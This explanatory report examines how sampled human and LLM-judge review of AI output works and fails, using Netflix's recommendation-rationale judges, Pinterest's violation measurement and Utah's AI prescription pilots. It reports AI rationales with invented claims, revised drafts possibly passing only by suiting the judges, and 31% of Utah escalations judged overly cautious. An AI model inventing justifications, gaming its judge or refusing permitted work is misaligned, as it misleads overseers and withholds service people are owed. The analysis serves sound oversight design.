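A majority vote removes most of the false flags but catches few additional faults. When each reviewer has less than a 50% chance of noticing a fault, a majority is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. At the 41% catch rate from the LLM-explanation group, for example, a majority of three would catch 36%. An operator looking for new faults should therefore also have someone read the texts that only one reviewer flagged. In this example, that person would read about 45 texts if they read every text with at least one flag.

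Real reviewers' errors overlap, so the gains from adding reviewers will be smaller. In DeepMind's first experiment, individual raters were right 75% of the time and the majority of about five or six was right 81% of the time. For visual search, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

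*Errors in visual search* suggests why a second reviewer helps only sometimes. People missed clearly visible targets mostly at random, so another look could find them, but they tended to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. A wrong release year is probably like a visible target. An unsuitable comparison between two little-known comedians is more like a faint one, so a reviewer who knows stand-up comedy would help more than a third generalist.

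### Planted errors

Operators can mix rationales with known faults into reviewers' ordinary work. Airport security does something similar with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was artificial, and those whose monthly results are too low have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting also improves the search itself. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among offset Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target and feedback led students to find a larger share of the other, unannounced targets. In a later experiment that also tracked eye movements, that share rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms stayed rare.

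However, when students had to look for both T and O and only one was ever planted, detection of the other didn't improve. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets had steered attention towards similar shapes without making people search more thoroughly. An operator who plants only wrong directors may therefore get better at finding those errors but not at finding invented viewing histories.

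Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases were no better than having two people read each image.

Planting texts also takes reviewers' time. At the rate Becker and colleagues used, reviewing 300 real rationales would mean reviewing another 60 planted ones. Fewer would still show how often reviewers catch known faults, which is a better-supported reason to plant them. The operator has to exclude the planted texts when estimating the failure rate.

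### Pass/fail criteria with written reasons

Netflix's raters give pass/fail verdicts and write down why a text fails. This seems better than asking for a score from 1 to 5, because a question like "Does the record list this director?" has a definite answer, while a reviewer asked "How faithful is this explanation?" can reward good prose. The experts in *HELM* answered the broader question and rated GPT-4 above the more accurate templates.

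That comparison is only indirect support, because *HELM* didn't also ask the experts for pass/fail verdicts. None of the experiments described here tests both formats on the same rationales, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Wardatzky and colleagues invited people to give reasons, but in an optional box after a set of ratings, and agreement remained very low.

Written reasons are more clearly useful after the verdict. If a reviewer writes "the record says Lena Ortiz, not Nora Hale", another person can confirm the fault or dismiss the flag in a few seconds. That would remove many of the 15 false flags in the example without requiring three readings of every text. It would not catch bad rationales that reviewers passed, because a pass comes with no written reason to check. If reviewers marked which field of the record supports each claim, their passes could be checked too, but the marking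 would slow them down.

Promising changes to instructions still need testing. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prevalence effect vanished when people were asked to pick the object most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But the effect came back when other researchers then had people decide whether the chosen object was a target. Asking reviewers to name the most doubtful claim in each rationale before they pass or fail it could run into the same problem.

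## Reports from deployed systems: Netflix, Pinterest and Utah's prescription pilots

The operator of a live service doesn't know in advance which faults reviewers should find, unlike an experimenter who plants an error, such as a wrong director, in a rationale. Few operators have published how they review AI output by sample, but Netflix has described its full process for recommendation rationales. Pinterest has published an account of related work on posts that break content policies, and the state of Utah has published one on AI decisions about prescriptions.

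### Netflix's gate and revision loop

Kong and colleagues describe experiments that ran for months, including a five-week test on the Netflix mobile app with tens of millions of members. The system produced hundreds of thousands of rationales a week for a few thousand dollars in model costs. When one of the three judges rejected a draft, the generator received that judge's written reason and could try up to three more times. Over 75% of the rationales eventually passed. Netflix dropped the rest because it preferred showing no rationale to showing a bad one.

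The team tested four generators on a sample of 1,000 texts to see how much retrying helps. The three strong generators achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four revisions. The weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after 12 revisions. These pass rates are based on the judges' verdicts, so the revised texts may have been better or only more acceptable to the judges.

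Retries also weaken the gate against faults that the generator can't fix, such as an error in the film's record. If every draft of a text is bad and the judge catches 85% of bad drafts, the chance that it passes at least one of four drafts is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%. This assumes that the four verdicts are independent, and a judge that always recognised the fault would block every draft. Still, this risk is a good reason to review texts served after revision separately, as Netflix does.

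Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the generator has got worse. A model update that made the judge stricter would cause the same fall, so an operator should re-score a fixed set of human-labelled texts with the judge before attributing the fall to the generator.

### Tuning the judges on human reasons

Netflix improves a judge by rewriting its rubric without changing the underlying model. To do this, it uses a benchmark of about 900 human-labelled texts, which include examples written by writing experts, LLM-written texts close to the line between pass and fail, and real output from before the launch. Every text that a person marked as failing comes with a written reason.

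In each round of tuning, the judge labels the benchmark texts with the current rubric. A second LLM, the meta-judge, then decides whether the judge and the human gave the same reason for each text that both marked as failing. A third LLM rewrites the rubric using the texts where the judge gave the wrong verdict, or the right verdict for the wrong reason. The system keeps whichever rubric scores best on texts set aside for validation.

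The judge's reasons matter because the generator uses them as instructions. If a rationale names the wrong director and the judge rejects it for its tone, the rejection is correct, but the generator will change the tone and may leave the wrong name.

The score that decides between rubrics is

3 × (share of bad texts failed) + (share of good texts passed) + (share of bad texts failed for the right reason)

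A rubric with 90%, 80% and 70% on these measures scores 4.20. One with 80%, 95% and 80% scores 4.15, so it ranks lower even though it rejects only a quarter as many good texts. Netflix accepts this tradeoff because the generator can revise a good text that the judge rejected, but nobody can recall a bad text that members have already seen.

Kong and colleagues compared this method with a version that used only wrong verdicts, over eight random splits of the benchmark. On the first condition, using the reasons raised the catch rate more, but the judge also rejected more good texts. On the second, the original rubric was already close to its ceiling, and the two methods did equally well. On the third, the version without reasons produced such poor rubrics that the system kept essentially the original one, while the version with reasons improved both the catch rate and agreement on reasons.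 The eight splits reshuffle the same 900 or so texts, so they provide little evidence of how the gain would carry over to new kinds of text.

The meta-judge matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. Kong and colleagues don't report what share of the pairs agreed, and if nearly all did, a meta-judge that always answered "same reason" would also score highly. They point out that the judge and the meta-judge use the same family of models and may therefore make the same mistakes.

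### The weekly sample and its alert

Each week, Netflix samples about 300 texts from those served at the first attempt, those served after revision, and those dropped. It keeps the proportions of these groups the same from week to week and favours newer titles. At least three raters label each text.

The sample's purpose is to check the judges. For each of the three measures used in tuning, the team scores the judge and every individual rater against the majority verdict. An alert occurs if

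judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The team applies this rule to the whole sample and separately to newly added titles, where it expects drift to appear first. An alert leads to re-tuning.

A fixed limit, such as a catch rate of 80%, would penalise the judge in a week with unusually hard texts. Under Netflix's rule, hard texts make the raters disagree more, which lowers the limit. However, a careless rater has the same effect. Here is the limit for three invented panels:

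| Catch rates of the three raters | Average | Standard deviation | Alert if the judge is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, 90%, 95% | 91% | 3.6 points | 84% |
| 80%, 90%, 95% | 88% | 7.6 points | 73% |
| 60%, 90%, 95% | 82% | 18.9 points | 44% |

With the third panel, the judge could miss more than half of the bad texts without causing an alert. An operator using this rule should therefore also set a minimum that doesn't depend on the raters, and look into any week when the raters' scores are far apart.

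### How precise the alert can be

A standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very uncertain. If rater scores follow a bell curve, the estimate will be between about a sixth of the true value and nearly twice it in 95% of weeks. A judge exactly as good as the raters would fall below the limit in about 11% of comparisons, compared with the 2% or so that people usually associate with two standard deviations.

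The comparison is also slightly unfair to the judge, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Suppose three raters each catch 70% of bad texts, independently of each other, and never fail a good one. Measured against the majority, each rater appears to catch 81%, because a text counts as bad only if at least two of them caught it. A judge that also catches 70% scores 70%. Comparing each rater with a majority of the others would remove this advantage, but avoiding ties requires at least four raters.

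The judge's score is uncertain too. If 30 of the 300 texts are bad and the judge catches 85% of them, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/30), or about 6.5 percentage points. If only ten of the bad texts are for new titles, the standard error for those is about 11 points. Netflix doesn't publish how many bad texts its samples contain. Because its samples include dropped texts, the number is probably well above the six expected in a plain random sample with a 2% failure rate.

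The rule can still detect a large change if the raters' catch rates are similar. Suppose their average catch rate is 88% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the limit is 78%. If the judge's true catch rate fell from 85% to 70%, a sample with 30 bad texts would trigger an alert in 84% of weeks. If the rate stayed at 85%, the sample would still trigger an alert in 15% of weeks. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the limit would be 68%, and a judge at 70% would trigger an alert in only 41% of weeks.

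The catch rate in this sample also depends on how many texts come from each group, so it doesn't measure the catch rate on live output. Suppose that out of 100,000 texts, 65,000 pass at once, 12,000 pass after revision and 23,000 fail every time, and that 5%, 10% and 50% of the texts in these groups, respectively, are bad. If reviewers read 100 from each group, they find 65 bad texts, of which the judge stopped 50, or 77%. If they read 200, 50 and 50, they find 40, of which it stopped 25, or 63%. With selection weights, both samples give 72%. The alert doesn't need weights, because it scores the judge and the raters on the same texts, but a published catch rate or failure rate would.

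### Faults that reviewers found by reading

The five-week test produced no alerts, either on the full samples or on the new titles. The people reading those samples still kept finding patterns of faults, and Kong and colleagues describe three of them.

Some borderline texts passed or failed depending on how confidently they stated a comparison, even when the recommendation was equally good. In an invented example, "if you loved that film, you'll love this one" might fail, while "shares some of that film's humour" would pass. The judge can pass such texts when the raters fail them, or the reverse, so a systematic problem with phrasing can look like ordinary noise in the agreement scores.

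Another pattern, weak comparisons between stand-up specials, was specific to one genre. If two of the 30 bad texts in a week's sample compare stand-up specials and the judge misses both, its expected catch rate falls from 85% to about 79%, a drop of less than one standard error. But a person who reads both bad comparisons, with similar reasons written beside them, can see at once what they have in common.

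In the remaining pattern, texts met every required condition but were confusing or oddly framed. Agreement scores can't detect this fault at any sample size. If the guidelines don't forbid confusing texts, a rater who follows them and the judge will both pass such a text, which counts as agreement.

These patterns are probably the paper's most useful result for anyone designing a review scheme, because the faults occurred in real output and weren't planted. But Kong and colleagues don't report how many texts showed each pattern, how long it took someone to notice it, or whether the failure rate fell after Netflix rewrote its guidelines in response. They also can't list the patterns that readers missed.

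### What five weeks without an alert show

The absence of alerts is some evidence in the judges' favour. The team made at least 30 comparisons, covering three measures, two sets of titles and five weeks. If a judge no better than a typical rater had an 11% chance of an alert on each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would avoid any alerts only about 3% of the time. The real chance is higher because the comparisons overlap heavily. Even so, the result suggests either that the judges matched the majority better than most individual raters did, or that the raters disagreed so much that the limit was easy to meet. The raters' scores would show which, but Netflix hasn't published them.

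Five weeks is also too short to show that alerts are rare. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, five weeks without an alert are compatible with a process that causes one in up to 45% of weeks. Kong and colleagues say they can't tell how the scheme would cope with changes over a year, and that no alert has yet led to re-tuning in live use.

The alert compares the judges with people, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rationales. If the generator began writing twice as many bad rationales and the judges still caught the same share, members would see about twice as many of them, but the alert wouldn't go off. An operator needs a separate alert for the weighted failure rate of the rationales it serves.

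Netflix could test its alert directly with data it already has. It could run an older rubric or a weaker model on the stored weekly samples, which already have human labels, and count how often the alert fires. It could also have a judge pass every stand-up text, to see how large a genre has to be before the alert fires. These tests would take almost no human time.

The paper also reports how the rationales affected viewing. Members who saw a rationale watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to them playing something. Both differences were statistically significant. But no group received rationales without the judges' checks, so the experiment can't show whether the checks made a difference. The studies of users found that people can like a rationale that contains invented claims.

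Netflix also received no complaints about the quality of the rationales during the test. This is weak evidence, especially since the measured frequency of policy violations at Pinterest was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

### Pinterest's daily measurement of rare violations

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year and estimates what share of views on Pinterest go to posts that break a given policy. Estimating how often rationales contain a rare, serious fault, such as offensive content or a dangerous claim about a drug, is the same statistical problem.

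Each post gets a sampling weight of

views × risk score

where the risk score comes from an existing safety model. (The full formula adds a small constant to the score, so that every post has some chance of selection.) Suppose posts A and B each have 1,000 views, with scores of 0.01 and 0.5. B is then 50 times as likely as A to enter the sample. Selection weights correct for this in the estimate, so the score affects which posts the system examines but never counts as a verdict.

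An LLM then labels the sampled posts, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest uses the measurement for a new policy, the LLM's labels must agree closely enough with human majority verdicts and meet a quality standard on a reference set that the experts labelled. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically repeats the reference test to look for drift.

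Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few posts that were unlikely to be sampled then carried enormous weight. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less accurate, the estimate stayed correct on average but its interval widened by 63%.

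If the risk model systematically gives low scores to a new kind of violation, few of these violations will enter the sample, and each one that does will move the estimate sharply. The estimate remains unbiased but becomes erratic. Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until somebody has examined it. The system labels the same posts again, and experts check the posts that most affect the result. Some turn out to be a new type of violation, some show that the policy is ambiguous, and some are the LLM's mistakes.

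False flags are the main danger when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half its flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false flags. It corrects the published figure for the LLM's errors when the false-flag rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured frequency, or when the gap between the LLM's and people's results approaches the smallest change the system should detect. For a violation measured at 0.1%, the first threshold is 0.01%, and showing that the false-flag rate is below it would take about 30,000 non-violating posts without a false flag. The team reports that the LLM's accuracy is within about 3.2% of human reviewers', but such a comparison can't rule out a false-flag rate high enough to require correction.

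Pinterest's daily samples contain between 10,000 and 100,000 labels, depending on the policy. Pinterest expects these samples to detect a change of 5 to 6.5% in the weekly average, relative to its usual level, and it alerts the person on call when a change exceeds the detectable size. By comparison, a chart based on 300 human reviews a week usually misses a 50% rise, from 2% to 3%. A large sample can also be broken down into smaller slices. In a sample of 50,000 drawn by views alone, a slice with 1% of views would get about 500 labels, compared with three in a sample of 300 human reviews.

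Dobi and colleagues add that, in many policy areas, daily variation comes more from changes in the mix of topics and in how the LLM interprets ambiguous cases than from sampling error. A larger sample would not remove either of these sources of variation.

For rationales, the design makes most sense as a middle layer. A cheap judge could score every rationale, a better, more expensive LLM could label a few thousand chosen by views and the judge's score, and people could check a random sample of the LLM's labels. To label a rationale, the LLM would also need the film's record and the viewer's history, whereas a post alone often shows whether it breaks a policy.

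### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

In Utah, physicians review an AI's decisions about patients. Doctronic's AI asks a patient about a drug that a doctor has already prescribed, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. At first, physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but published accounts differ on when this stops. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it after the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts it after the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

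Both descriptions have a basis, because the state changed the rule. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025 specifies 250 patients. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total, but now each medication group advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions within that group. The Office must also approve each move to the next phase.

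The new rule is much better at detecting systematic failures. If blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, the first 250 renewals overall would include about five of them. Even if all five were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 45%. If physicians review 250 renewals of blood thinners and find no errors, the upper limit is 1.2%.

Reviewing renewals by medication group can still miss a problem with a single drug. The agreement's cardiovascular class includes more than 35 drugs, from common blood-pressure tablets to flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat. If the state's medication groups follow those classes, 250 renewals would cover each drug fewer than seven times on average, and rarer ones perhaps once or never. Even if seven renewals of one drug were all correct, the upper limit on its error rate would be 35%. The state has since removed flecainide from the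 list, along with butalbital, a headache drug.

After the first phase, the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the AI has sent the renewal to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. The signed agreement is the more authoritative source, although the parties can amend it.

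The agreement calls the final review "a structured sampling approach" but doesn't explain how Doctronic would choose the cases. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Most of the wrong renewals would never reach a reviewer. At that stage, patients depend mainly on the automatic checks, the pharmacist and an LLM judge that reviews every conversation.

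### Whether the physicians review the AI's reasons

Under the agreement, the system will log every decision point and make it available for review, so the physicians should have access to the AI's reasons. The agreement also calls for them to assess the quality of its "clinical reasoning", along with its history-taking, its check for drug interactions and whether the renewal was appropriate.

It does not specify whether a physician sees the AI's recommendation and reasons before forming an opinion. An AI's verdict and reasons easily swayed people in the experiments on reviewers, so it would be safer for physicians to decide from the patient's answers before reading the AI's reasons.

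The published results record whether physicians agreed with the renewal, without separately judging the rationale, so a correct renewal with a false rationale counts as a success. Suppose the AI renews a blood-pressure tablet "because recent laboratory tests were normal" when the patient has had no recent tests. The physician might still approve the renewal on other grounds, and the agreement rate would not reveal the error, which could affect other patients.

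### The early agreement figures

In May 2026, Utah released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

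When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. This procedure favors the AI, because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommendation and, like the first, approved 91% of them. Six of those percentage points would come from the disputed cases, so both physicians would have approved only 85% of recommendations.

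State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That makes the 91% figure look better, since no system can agree with every reviewer when the reviewers differ. But the clinicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could also agree because they all lacked the same fact. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the AI and both physicians could agree on a renewal that a doctor with the patient's full record would refuse.

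The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Even with a full 250 cases, the 95% interval around 91% agreement would run from about 87 to 94%. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 250 cases would have only a 22% chance of including one. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the analysis of those disagreements.

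The agreement names physician concordance as a benchmark but sets no pass mark for it. A later pilot with Legion Health, whose AI also renews prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first test allows up to four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass it about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time.

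Legion's 98% bar also puts pressure on reviewers to approve. If two careful physicians agree on only about 91% of cases, even a careful physician in the AI's place would fail the test, unless Legion's cases are much easier. A system could then pass because reviewers had become too lenient. Including a few cases with known errors would help show whether a system passed for that reason or because it was good.

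The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, arguing that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. Agreement rates can't fully resolve this objection, because they measure whether the physician would have made the same decision from the same answers, not what a conversation with the patient might have uncovered.

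### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla Health's can start a treatment. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company offer the service for 12 months from launch. The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, using a short list of creams and gels.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample. The state's own description adds conditions but differs on the last stage:

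| Pilot | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Until 250 filled prescriptions in a medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly |
| Nolla Health, according to Bruce | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |
| Nolla Health, according to the state | Two physicians per prescription | After at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | At least 10% a month |

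A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that forces the AI to block the request or hand it to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a pilot of this kind must miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before it can advance. Only patients who have such a condition test this requirement. If 5% of 300 patients do, there are 15 hard stops to catch, and catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%. Simulated patients would be a much better test, because every one of them could have a hard stop. The state says that independent auditors will stress-test the guardrails, which could include using simulated patients.

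The pilot also requires the company to report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. For a medical service, responding to a single event is more sensible than waiting for a monthly failure rate to rise. However, this depends on the company learning about the harm, and a patient who stops using a cream because it irritates their skin may never tell anyone.

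### What operators leave out of their reports

Operators' reports contain evidence that experiments can't provide. Pinterest's year of daily runs shows that a company can sustain such a measurement, and Netflix's reviewers found faults that nobody had deliberately introduced. The reports also include costs and practical compromises, such as dropping nearly a quarter of all texts.

The operator, however, decides what to measure and publish. Citing confidentiality, Netflix withholds its required conditions and Pinterest withholds its actual violation rates, so outsiders can't recalculate the main results. Companies whose review schemes failed have less reason to write about them, although the company behind the food-ordering chatbot did. Published reports therefore probably make such schemes look more reliable than they are.

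The reports would be much easier to assess if they also said how many items people reviewed in each group, how many of those were bad, how often the judge and each rater were wrong, and how many faults users found before the reviewers did. Netflix could publish these numbers without revealing its guidelines.

Independent reviewers can check some of the rest, and Utah has started a third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data. If the company's physicians had wrongly approved 5% of renewals, outside physicians who reread 100 randomly chosen approvals would almost certainly see at least one mistake. If the error rate were 1%, the chance would be 63%. The outside physicians would also need the patients' full health records or a way to contact the patients, because rereading the conversation can't reveal a side effect the AI never asked about.
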